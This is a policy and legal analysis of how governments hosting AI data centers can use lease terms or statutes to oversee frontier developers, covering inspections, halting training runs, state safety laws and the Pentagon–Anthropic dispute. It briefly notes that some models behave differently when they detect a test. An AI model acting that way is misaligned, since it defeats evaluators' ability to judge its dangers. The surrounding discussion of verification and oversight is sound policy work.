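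U.S. officials generally don't need a warrant to observe a facility from outside. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a chemical plant from an airplane. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it ruled that aiming a heat sensor at a house was a search, but it relied on the special privacy of the home, so a heat survey of a data center would probably be allowed without a warrant.

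A government's access to meter readings is less certain. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search when its public utility recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable because the city was running a power grid, not looking for crimes. That argument would be weaker for a public power supplier that passed a developer's readings to safety officials, unless the developer had agreed.

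The simplest way for a host government to gain access to a developer's records is by contract. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), an engineer working on airplane wings for the Navy had signed contracts that let the government inspect his accounts. The government used that right to find evidence of fraud, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had given up his claim to privacy in those records. The Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds. A developer that agrees to let the government inspect its training logs would have trouble objecting when officials ask for them.

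However, the consent covers only what the developer agreed to. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), a landlord who smelled whiskey mash at a rented house let police in through a window. The government argued that landlords had a right to enter and check for damage, but the Court ruled that such a right didn't allow him to consent to a police search. FBI agents therefore couldn't safely rely on the Oak Ridge entry clause to look for evidence of a crime. Similarly, if Brookfield agreed to inspections at Paducah, its agreement might not cover the servers of a developer that was its subtenant, so the host should get the developer's own signature.

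An inspector with access to the servers may also find customers' conversations with the model. Federal law generally bars companies that store such messages from giving the contents to the government without legal process, and the developer can't waive its users' rights for them, so the log clause should exclude user data.

### Which safety questions inspection can answer

| Question | With an ordinary entry clause and power readings | With the extra terms |
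|---|---|---|
| Could a run above a given size have finished here? | Often possible to rule out, hard to confirm | Yes, if the logs match the power readings |
| Did the developer stop a run when told to? | Usually, if the hall's power use falls sharply | Yes, at this site |
| Is the building secure against thieves? | Partly, from the locks, guards and visitor records | Better, if experts can also test the network |
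| Did the developer run the promised safety test? | No | Yes, if evaluators ran it or watched |
| Is the model dangerous? | No | Partly, for the dangers that evaluators test |
| Is the developer training the same model elsewhere? | No | Only if the developer reports it |

A host government is best placed to verify a halt. When a 50,000-chip run stops, the site's power use should fall by tens of megawatts within minutes, and the developer can hide the drop only by giving the chips other work. A host with a step-in right can therefore check compliance without accessing the servers, as long as the step-in clause requires the chips to stay idle.

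A host government is least able to assess how dangerous a model is. Evaluators can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but if they fail to get that help, the model may still provide it under different instructions. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. A host that can win only one of the extra terms should still ask for evaluator access, because the others mostly let it measure how much computing the developer used, which is at best a rough guide to what the model can do.

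## Choosing between lease conditions and legislation

A government that wants outside experts to test models before release can make this a condition of a data center lease, or a legislature can require it of every developer. In January 2025 the US government planned to put similar requirements into its data center leases, but it dropped the plan six months later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that apply to frontier developers wherever they train their models.

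### The lease conditions of Executive Order 14141

Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order required the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three federal sites for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could produce a model about as capable as the best of its time. The departments were to choose companies by June 30, 2025, and the data centers were to be fully operating by the end of 2027.

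Bidders had to describe the training they planned to do on the site and propose security measures, which the departments would consider when choosing a winner. The leases would then go well beyond rent and land use. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) lists ten kinds of term, and four of them concerned the developer's models and money:

- Tenants would follow federal standards for protecting everything at the site, including model weights.
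- Whoever owned or operated the data center would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's testing body, so that it could help evaluate the risks of models trained, stored or run there.
- Tenants would take part in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security. Where purchasing law allowed, they would also offer the government those models for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates.
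- Tenants would report who had invested in the site and in the models running on it, and would exclude investors whom the departments rejected on national security grounds.

The other terms covered matters such as new clean power, American-made chips and plans to rent spare computing capacity to startups.

These conditions had gaps. The order bound only companies that contracted with the two departments, which at a site like Paducah would be Brookfield, not the AI developer. A memorandum of understanding is also often not legally binding. The order did not require a developer to pass a test, or to wait for the results before releasing a model. It mentioned penalties only for breaking the hardware security regulations that the Defense Department was to issue within a year.

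On July 23, 2025, before those regulations were due, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). One sentence in it revoked the earlier order. No company had yet signed a lease under that earlier order.

| Subject | Order 14141, January 2025 | Order 14318, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Defense and Energy lease sites by competition | Energy and Interior offer sites; Defense leases by competition |
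| Projects it favors | Data centers able to train models near the state of the art | AI data centers needing over 100 megawatts, and the equipment they depend on |
| Permits | Faster | Faster |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched to use hour by hour | Support for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Security of model weights | Federal standards written into the lease | No such term |
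| Evaluation of models | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | No such term |
| Federal access to models | Market terms or better | No such term |
| Reporting on investors | Required | No such term |

Gibson Dunn suggested in January 2025 that AI infrastructure might be common ground between the two administrations. It was right about land and permits, but the conditions on models all disappeared.

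The new order doesn't forbid such conditions, so each agency can still write its own. The Army's ownership and cybersecurity rules at its nine newest bases partly overlap with the old security and investor terms, as do the foreign-influence clauses that the Energy Department might have required at Oak Ridge. But neither the Army's rules nor the Energy Department's clauses cover what a model can do.

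### Why a government might choose a lease

A lease can be quicker than a law. Order 14141 gave the departments less than six months to choose tenants, while the audits required by Illinois's law of July 2026 will not begin until 2028. But the advantage shrinks if the facility has not yet been built. The first segments at Paducah are due in 2028, so a testing clause agreed there today would first apply to a model at about the time the Illinois audits begin.

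Leases can also be more specific than legislation, which has to be general enough to cover every company. A host can name the data hall, the meter and the number of hours a developer has to stop a run. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, but it leaves most of the content to the company.

Consent also helps the government because, as with inspections, officials don't need a statute that clearly lets them demand what the developer has already agreed to. The Constitution still limits the conditions a government may attach to a lease.

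The main attraction of lease conditions is that a landlord can threaten a developer with far larger losses than a state attorney general can. Under the Illinois act, a first violation costs a developer at most $1 million. At the rate used earlier for Paducah, idle equipment would lose that much value in about 38 minutes. However, the landlord would also pay much more than the attorney general to carry out its threat.

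### Objections to regulation by contract

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, makes the fullest case against regulation by contract in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), which examines the Pentagon's purchases of AI services rather than its leases. In January 2026, a memo from the defense secretary required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on February 27 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

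OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, after a few days of negotiation. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was announcing new contract language on social media, under which the system would not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. Tillipman notes that without a definition of surveillance, "intentionally" might exempt information about Americans that the system produced as a by-product of another task.

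She draws several objections from this episode. Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Outsiders usually can't read the full text, and in this case OpenAI didn't disclose the type of contract, which determines how either side can enforce it. The parties can also change the terms if both agree, without a vote or a hearing.

If the Energy Department agreed to a testing clause in one developer's lease at Portsmouth, the clause would not bind developers on private land. The public might learn of it only from a press release, and a later energy secretary could agree to delete it or choose not to enforce it.

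A lease that refers to outside standards can become weaker without being amended. Order 14141 tied its security terms to guidelines chosen by the Commerce Department and the AI Safety Institute. If a developer had signed a lease with those terms, the next administration could have made them meaningless by weakening the guidelines. A host that refers to an updated safety standard, as suggested earlier, should therefore name a body it doesn't control or make the standard in force at signing the minimum.

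Tillipman also objects that a contractor's remedies come too late. If the government misuses a product, the supplier usually has to keep working and claim money afterward. This objection is weak against safety conditions in a lease, because the government, as host, can evict the tenant or halt a run. But it does give developers good reason to worry about the promises they receive in return, such as a promise that officials won't copy their weights.

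The government may also fail to ask for useful terms. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (2026), Tillipman argues that the more serious failure is that the government cannot get adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial channels. A lease can be as detailed as the parties like, but the officials negotiating it must want those details and know what to request. An agency that mainly wants a cleaned-up site and a power plant may not press for evaluator access.

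### Using cloud companies as intermediaries

Governments could also work through the companies that supply the computing power. Heim and colleagues propose making the oversight roles described earlier, from keeping records to cutting off customers, legal duties for these providers. They mean this to complement rules for developers and compare it with what governments already ask of other industries. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks have to keep records and help stop money laundering.

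Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order on AI, required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the record-keeping to American customers whose computing use reached frontier levels.

A government can use a lease to get some of the powers it would otherwise need legislation for. If a cloud company ran the machines at a federal campus, the lease could require it to identify every customer above a set size, keep usage records and halt a training run on the government's instruction. The company would copy those terms into its customers' contracts, so they would apply to developers that Executive Order 14141 might have missed.

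But a developer that disliked the terms could rent from the same company at a private site. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that unless several governments adopt the scheme, training could move to the countries with the weakest oversight. They also want the rules to cover companies that supply their own computing power. A lease could bind such a company only on federal land, and the company would then be reporting on itself. Legislation can cover every provider, penalize false records and protect providers from lawsuits by customers they were legally required to cut off.

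### What the statutes do

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

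Illinois added an annual independent audit, which neither of the other laws requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require on-site review and forbid copying. A redacted report then goes to the public and the state. The audit checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, but doesn't establish whether a model is safe.

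The state laws apply because of where a company does business, not where its chips are. The Illinois act would cover a developer that trained its model at Paducah and sold it in Chicago. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. But it exempts Empire AI, a state-funded computing consortium for universities, which shows that a legislature can leave a gap where its own government is the host.

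The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act applies to developers that offer models in the EU, including those that train in the United States. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

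| | Federal lease | Illinois | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Companies that sign, plus subtenants if the lease provides for them | Frontier developers active in Illinois | Frontier developers active in New York, with some exemptions | Developers offering models in the EU |
| What the public sees | Possibly very little | Framework, model reports, redacted audit | Framework, model reports | A summary of training data; regulators get most safety documents |
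| How it changes | Both sides agree, or the host stops enforcing it | New legislation, or federal law overriding it | New legislation, or federal law overriding it | EU legislation, with some updates by the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | Loss of the site, or whatever the lease sets | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
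| Challenge by the developer | Usually a claim for money after losing the site | Defends itself in court before paying | Defends itself in court before paying | Asks the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine |

The penalties in the table are for breaching the main safety duties. After a hearing before the agency, New York and Illinois also fine companies that fail to file ownership and contact details.

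Statutes are less durable than the table might suggest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, before the act had taken effect, she signed amendments that replaced its text with a version closer to California's law, which applies in New York from January 1, 2027. Government Technology reported in December 2025 that an executive order also threatened states that regulate AI with the loss of broadband funding.

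Still, lawmakers had to amend the New York act in public, and anyone can compare the two versions. The conditions in Order 14141 ended with one signature, and if a host quietly agreed to drop a clause from a signed lease, outsiders might not find out for years.

AI developers sometimes support legislation. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. A developer that already runs safety checks has a commercial reason to want a law, since its rivals would then have to pay for them too. A lease condition gives the developer a reason to object, because only the tenant pays.

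### Independent testing before release, by lease and by law

Suppose a government wants independent evaluators to have 30 days with every new frontier model, and wants developers to delay release until the evaluators report. Developer A trains on a federal campus, and Developer B trains on private land in Texas.

#### Writing the rule into the lease

The clause would apply to Developer A through A's contract with the campus's main tenant. It should cover any model that has been trained, modified or run on the site. Otherwise A could do the last week of training elsewhere and argue that the result was a different model. If A released a model early, the host could end the lease or collect a payment fixed in advance.

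Developer B would have no such duty. If each month's head start were worth $100 million in profit and A released three models a year, the clause would cost A about $300 million a year. That is nearly eight times the ground rent estimated earlier for the whole Paducah campus, so even free land wouldn't make up for it. A would accept the clause only if the federal site offered something worth more, such as power two years sooner. It might also keep its best models off the site and use the campus for older ones.

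B could still volunteer for testing. The federal testing center that succeeded the AI Safety Institute has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An executive order of June 2, 2026, added a framework for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order also created classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

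Trump's executive order on AI cyber threats doesn't require developers to get a license or clearance (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). A developer could take part in the voluntary process when it had time and skip it when a rival was about to release a better model, which is when a hurried release is most likely.

#### Relying on the existing laws

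The Illinois and New York acts would cover both A and B if they offered their models in those states, but neither act contains the 30-day rule. They require a large developer to summarize its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can publish this on the day of release, and it could truthfully report that no outsiders were involved.

The acts are stricter about promises. Each company's framework must describe how it uses outside evaluators, and failing to follow the framework is a violation. A developer that had promised 30 days of testing would have to provide it, unless it first weakened the promise and published the change and a justification within 30 days. In Illinois, an auditor might discover a breach, but perhaps a year after the model's release.

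The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave. The AI Act itself lets a company's own staff do this.

#### Passing a new federal law

A federal statute could make A and B wait the same 30 days. Neither would gain a head start, so most of the $300 million disadvantage would disappear. If the law applied to any model sold in the United States, foreign developers would have to wait too.

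Congress would have to specify who qualifies as an evaluator, which results would block a release, and how quickly a court would hear an appeal, all of which a lease could leave to negotiation. An error in the statute would affect the whole industry, whereas a host that set the wrong test in one lease could correct it in the next. The state would also probably need heavy fines and a court order against the release to enforce the rule against B, because it couldn't evict B from private land.

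Hosting would still help with Developer A, because evaluators could work inside the data center and the host could use its step-in right if the evaluators found a serious danger during training.

### Sorting rules between leases and statutes

A drafter should ask whether each rule would be worth having if only the tenants followed it. Guards and locked server halls protect the model weights stored there regardless of what other developers do. A delay before release protects the public much less if a competitor can publish an equally dangerous model the next day.

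A lease is the better tool for rules that require physical control of the site. Legislation may be needed to protect people who are not parties to the lease. For example, a lease can forbid a developer from punishing an employee who reports a danger, but the employee may not be able to enforce a contract between the government and the developer. The Illinois act protects such employees directly.

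Officials may have good reasons to keep the details of a building's security private, but the public needs to be able to check a rule about which models a company may release.

| Rule | Where it fits best | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights and server halls on the site | Lease | Useful even if only one company does it |
| Halting a training run | Lease | Needs the operator's help and control of the power |
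| Usage logs and meter readings | Lease | The host can compare one with the other |
| Government use of models or computing time | Lease or purchase contract | The two sides have to agree on a price |
| Reporting serious incidents | Statute | The model may have been trained anywhere |
| Protecting employees who report dangers | Statute | Employees don't sign the lease |
| Independent testing before release | Statute, with access for evaluators in the lease | Developers elsewhere would otherwise skip it |

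Until Congress legislates, a host may reasonably put some of the statutory rules into its leases. Incident reporting is a good candidate because it is a small burden on the tenant. The lease should provide that a later federal law on the same subject replaces the clause, so that the developer doesn't have to file two reports in different formats. Illinois's act is a model for this because it lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The act doesn't extend this to leases, so complying with a lease wouldn't excuse a tenant from the state's requirements.

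### A law that sets minimum lease terms

Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring certain terms in federal data center leases, much as the military leasing statute already does with the power to revoke. The law could apply to any lease for an AI data center above 100 megawatts, the threshold in Order 14318.

A statute might require leases to include security standards for model weights, separate meters for each data hall, a right to halt a training run, access for evaluators, and a duty to copy all of these terms into subleases and cloud contracts. Agencies would have to publish each lease, except for trade secrets and security details, and send Congress their reasons before dropping a term.

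If a statute required these terms, a president couldn't revoke them by executive order. If an agency left one out, a court might still read it into the lease, by analogy with the purchasing clause in *Christian*. Bidders would know the terms before they bid, so the agency wouldn't have to negotiate them with each developer. The law should apply only to new leases, renewals and major amendments, because adding duties to a signed lease could lead to claims like those in *Winstar*.

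Agencies could still enforce the terms weakly, so Congress might ask the Government Accountability Office, its auditor, to check enforcement each year. The law would also not cover developers on private land, which limits how demanding the minimum can be. Meters and locked halls would add little to the price of a campus, but a compulsory 30-day wait could send developers to private land, so Congress should put that rule in a law that covers all developers.

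## How a host can misuse its position, and safeguards against it

A clause that lets officials halt a dangerous training run also lets them threaten a developer over something unrelated to safety. The closest case so far is the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Officials punished the company after it refused to drop two limits on military use, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the punishment was lawful.

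### Four kinds of misuse

An official can threaten to evict a developer to get it to change its product. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". As a customer, the government applies that standard only to the models it pays for. If the Department of Energy wrote the same standard into OpenAI's hosting terms at Portsmouth, it could affect the models OpenAI sells to everyone. The developer might comply quietly, since adjusting a model's answers about politics would hurt it far less than losing a site.

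Officials can also reward or punish a developer for its political conduct, and they rarely have to mention politics. Under the Oak Ridge terms, the department could refuse a sublease for "any justifiable reason" and end a lease over foreign influence with no appeal. A developer whose chief executive had criticized the energy secretary would have trouble proving why its application was taking longer than a rival's.

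A host with several developers on its land decides whose chips to claim in an emergency and who gets scarce power first, and its advisers may have interests of their own. In September 2026 the Pentagon set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology. One of its leaders is Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with the other developers. Three watchdog groups sued over the panel's secrecy, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records because its lawyers were asking for trust without verification. The panel began months after the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, so it can't have caused that decision. But a host that took advice on data center leases from a similar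 panel would let one developer's owner influence how it treated his rivals.

A host's leniency is harder to notice. Suppose an Army base would have to spend $200 million on new generators before it could evict the developer that supplies its backup power. The developer can expect the Army to overlook any breach that matters less to the Army than spending the $200 million.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

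#### The terms in dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Once Claude Gov was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see what users asked it or shut it down, so it could enforce these limits only through the contract.

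In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

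Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. This is a serious concern because a commander can't rely on software that might refuse an order. Anthropic couldn't interfere during an operation, but training can make a model refuse a task without anyone intervening.

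#### The ultimatum, the designation and OpenAI's contract

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

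At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day.

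Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which accepted use for all lawful purposes. The limits it described on surveillance and autonomous weapons relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, and Amodei called them "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked. If those limits had real force, the Pentagon had punished one company for terms much like those it accepted from another. Otherwise, it had chosen the supplier that agreed to its terms. Any customer may do that, but customers don't normally try to cut the other supplier off from its business partners.

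Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the formal reasons for the designation afterward, in a four-page memo he wrote on March 2. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on March 3 under section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

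#### The rulings to date

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two statutes have different routes for review.

| Date in 2026 | Federal district court in California: section 3252 and the two social media orders | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court: section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks the court to review the designation |
| March 26 | Judge blocks the government's actions while the case continues | – |
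| April 8 | – | Court refuses to suspend the designation but speeds up the case |
| August 27 | Judge rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims | – |
| September 25 | – | Court upholds the designation, 2 to 1 |
| October 13 | – | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and should have let it respond before they acted. She also found that section 3252 covers an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

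The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under a broader statute, Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fit that wording regardless of Anthropic's motive, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also found that the contract dispute, rather than Anthropic's public advocacy, had caused the designation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct.

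The courts disagreed about the evidence as well as the law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Judge Lin had discounted what appear to be the same incidents. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial model, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the operation.

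The outcome may still change. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts under section 4713. The California injunction still blocks the other designation and related agency actions (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

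### What carries over from a customer to a landlord

Both supply chain statutes concern what the government buys, so neither lets a host evict a tenant. They could still matter at a site like Fort Bliss, where the Army wants part of the computing capacity. If the Army bought computing time from Carlyle, it could require Carlyle to keep a designated developer's products out of that work. Whether the Army could also make Carlyle refuse to rent space to the developer is much more doubtful.

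A government can do more damage to an AI developer as the host of its training compute than as a customer. Anthropic stood to lose up to $200 million under its Pentagon agreement, while a year of leaving Paducah idle would waste $14 billion of the equipment's useful life, 70 times as much. Anthropic did fear losing billions of dollars in revenue, but mainly because Hegseth's order reached beyond the Pentagon's own purchases.

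Hegseth's order could have cut Anthropic off from much of the computing power it uses for training. Amazon and Google supply that computing power, and both also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, his post required them to choose between the military and Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorized this part of the order. A government could therefore threaten a developer's access to computing power without being its landlord, though a lease would give it a firmer legal basis.

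The Pentagon's justification was its fear that soldiers would depend on a model that might refuse to work. The Department of Energy, as landlord at Paducah, wouldn't depend on its tenants' models in that way, so it would have a weaker reason to demand changes to them.

The officials' behavior is the part of this episode most likely to recur. They set a three-day deadline, announced a punishment before writing down their reasons, and kept negotiating while the punishment took effect. Officials who controlled a developer's lease could do the same, and a vague termination clause would make it easier.

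### How far the Constitution protects a tenant

In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas junior college declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract after he had publicly criticized its governing board. The Supreme Court held that he could sue even if he had no right to a new contract, because the government can't deny a benefit as punishment for speech. By the same logic, a developer could challenge a retaliatory revocation of its lease even if the lease let the Army revoke it at any time without giving a reason. This claim is separate from the bad-faith argument, which contractors usually lose.

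The Court extended the protection to government contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which a Kansas county had ended its contract with a trash hauler who often criticized the county board. On the same day, in *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, the Court let a towing company sue after a city dropped it because its owner wouldn't contribute to the mayor's campaign. But in *Umbehr* the Court left open whether a company with no existing relationship can sue. A developer that loses a competition for a site because of its politics may therefore have a harder case than one that loses its lease for the same reason.

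Under *Umbehr*, the contractor has to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the decision. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted anyway, or that its interests as a contracting party outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. Judge Lin thought this balancing didn't apply to Anthropic, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would win even if it applied. An ordinary eviction is a contractual decision, so a court would probably apply the balancing, and a tenant might get less protection than Anthropic did in California.

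The most useful case for judging lease conditions is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement as applied to American groups. It distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. A government host could therefore probably require a tenant to let evaluators test models trained on the site. It probably couldn't require the tenant to support the administration's AI policy or stop lobbying for state laws. A rule about the political content of a model's answers is harder to classify, especially if it covers the model wherever customers use it.

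*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is relevant to Paducah and Fort Bliss because it concerns government pressure through intermediaries. The NRA alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy and had offered them leniency on unrelated violations. The Court unanimously held that, if true, this violated the First Amendment. A host that told Brookfield to remove an outspoken subtenant in return for a relaxed inspection would risk the same claim.

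These cases give much more protection to a developer that speaks publicly than to one that only refuses a demand. Suppose a host demands that a developer remove a model's safety limits, the developer declines without saying anything in public, and the host doesn't renew its lease. The host can argue that the parties disagreed about a contract term, as the D.C. Circuit found in Anthropic's case. The developer would then have to rely on the unsettled argument that its training choices are protected expression. A developer that wants protection against demands for product changes should therefore get it in the lease.

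One advantage of a retaliation claim over a contract claim is that a federal district court can order officials to stop the retaliation. Anthropic obtained such an order 17 days after it sued. The government would probably argue that a dispute over a lease belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which can generally award only money. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about canceled teacher-training grants in a preliminary ruling in April 2025.

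None of this would help a developer against a foreign host. At Stargate UAE, for example, the First Amendment wouldn't restrain Emirati officials, so a developer would depend on its contract, including where the contract let it bring disputes.

### Safeguards and the time they take

**Listed grounds.** The host can act only for reasons written into the lease. A definition also limits Section 4713, but its word "manipulate" turned out to be broad enough to cover openly stated restrictions on a product. The National Law Review warns that the same reading could reach any supplier able to push software updates. A lease that allowed eviction for "a risk to national security" would be at least as broad. Each ground should depend on something an outsider can check, such as an evaluator's finding or a missed report. The lease should also bar the host from retaliating against the developer for public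 statements, lobbying, political donations, or refusing product changes the lease doesn't require.

Restricting a host to listed grounds for intervening doesn't delay its response to a danger on the list, but the host may lose weeks looking for a statute that covers any other danger. A general emergency ground that allowed only a halt and lapsed after seven days would fill most of that gap.

The lease should require the host to put its reasons in writing before a halt or an eviction, which takes a few hours for a halt and perhaps two weeks for an eviction. Section 3252 requires the secretary to conclude in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Hegseth signed that statement, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record showing that anyone had considered such measures. The lease should also make any eviction without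 written reasons invalid. Otherwise a court might excuse the omission, as the D.C. Circuit did when it treated the Pentagon's failure to follow section 4713's advance procedures as harmless.

**A separate decision-maker.** Michael negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the only analysis behind its designation. Even if he acted honestly, he had reason to see a difficult negotiation as a threat. A host that needs a tenant's computing time has the opposite incentive, to see no threat.

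Congress has dealt with this conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a new agency. Much of the commission's other work eventually passed to the Department of Energy, which now hosts data centers at its old sites. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department broke up an office that both collected oil revenue and inspected offshore rigs.

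In disputes over AI leases, an official from a department that gets no rent, power or computing time from the site could decide on penalties. Anyone with a financial interest in a rival developer should stay out of the decision. An official new to the site might need a week or two to understand a dispute, but a trained duty officer could approve a halt within hours. A separate department still can't resist the president, as the agencies' response on February 27 showed, so the lease also needs a reviewer outside the government.

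**Graduated remedies** help against both excessive and lenient enforcement. If eviction is the only penalty, a host that depends on its tenant will tend to ignore breaches. A lease could start with a warning, then allow fixed payments, a ban on installing new chips, a halt in one hall and finally eviction. The payments have to exceed what the developer gains from the breach. If a month's head start is worth $100 million, as assumed earlier, a developer that gains one and pays $10 million is still $90 million ahead. Going through every step in order could take months, so the host should be able to go straight to a halt when a listed danger is present.

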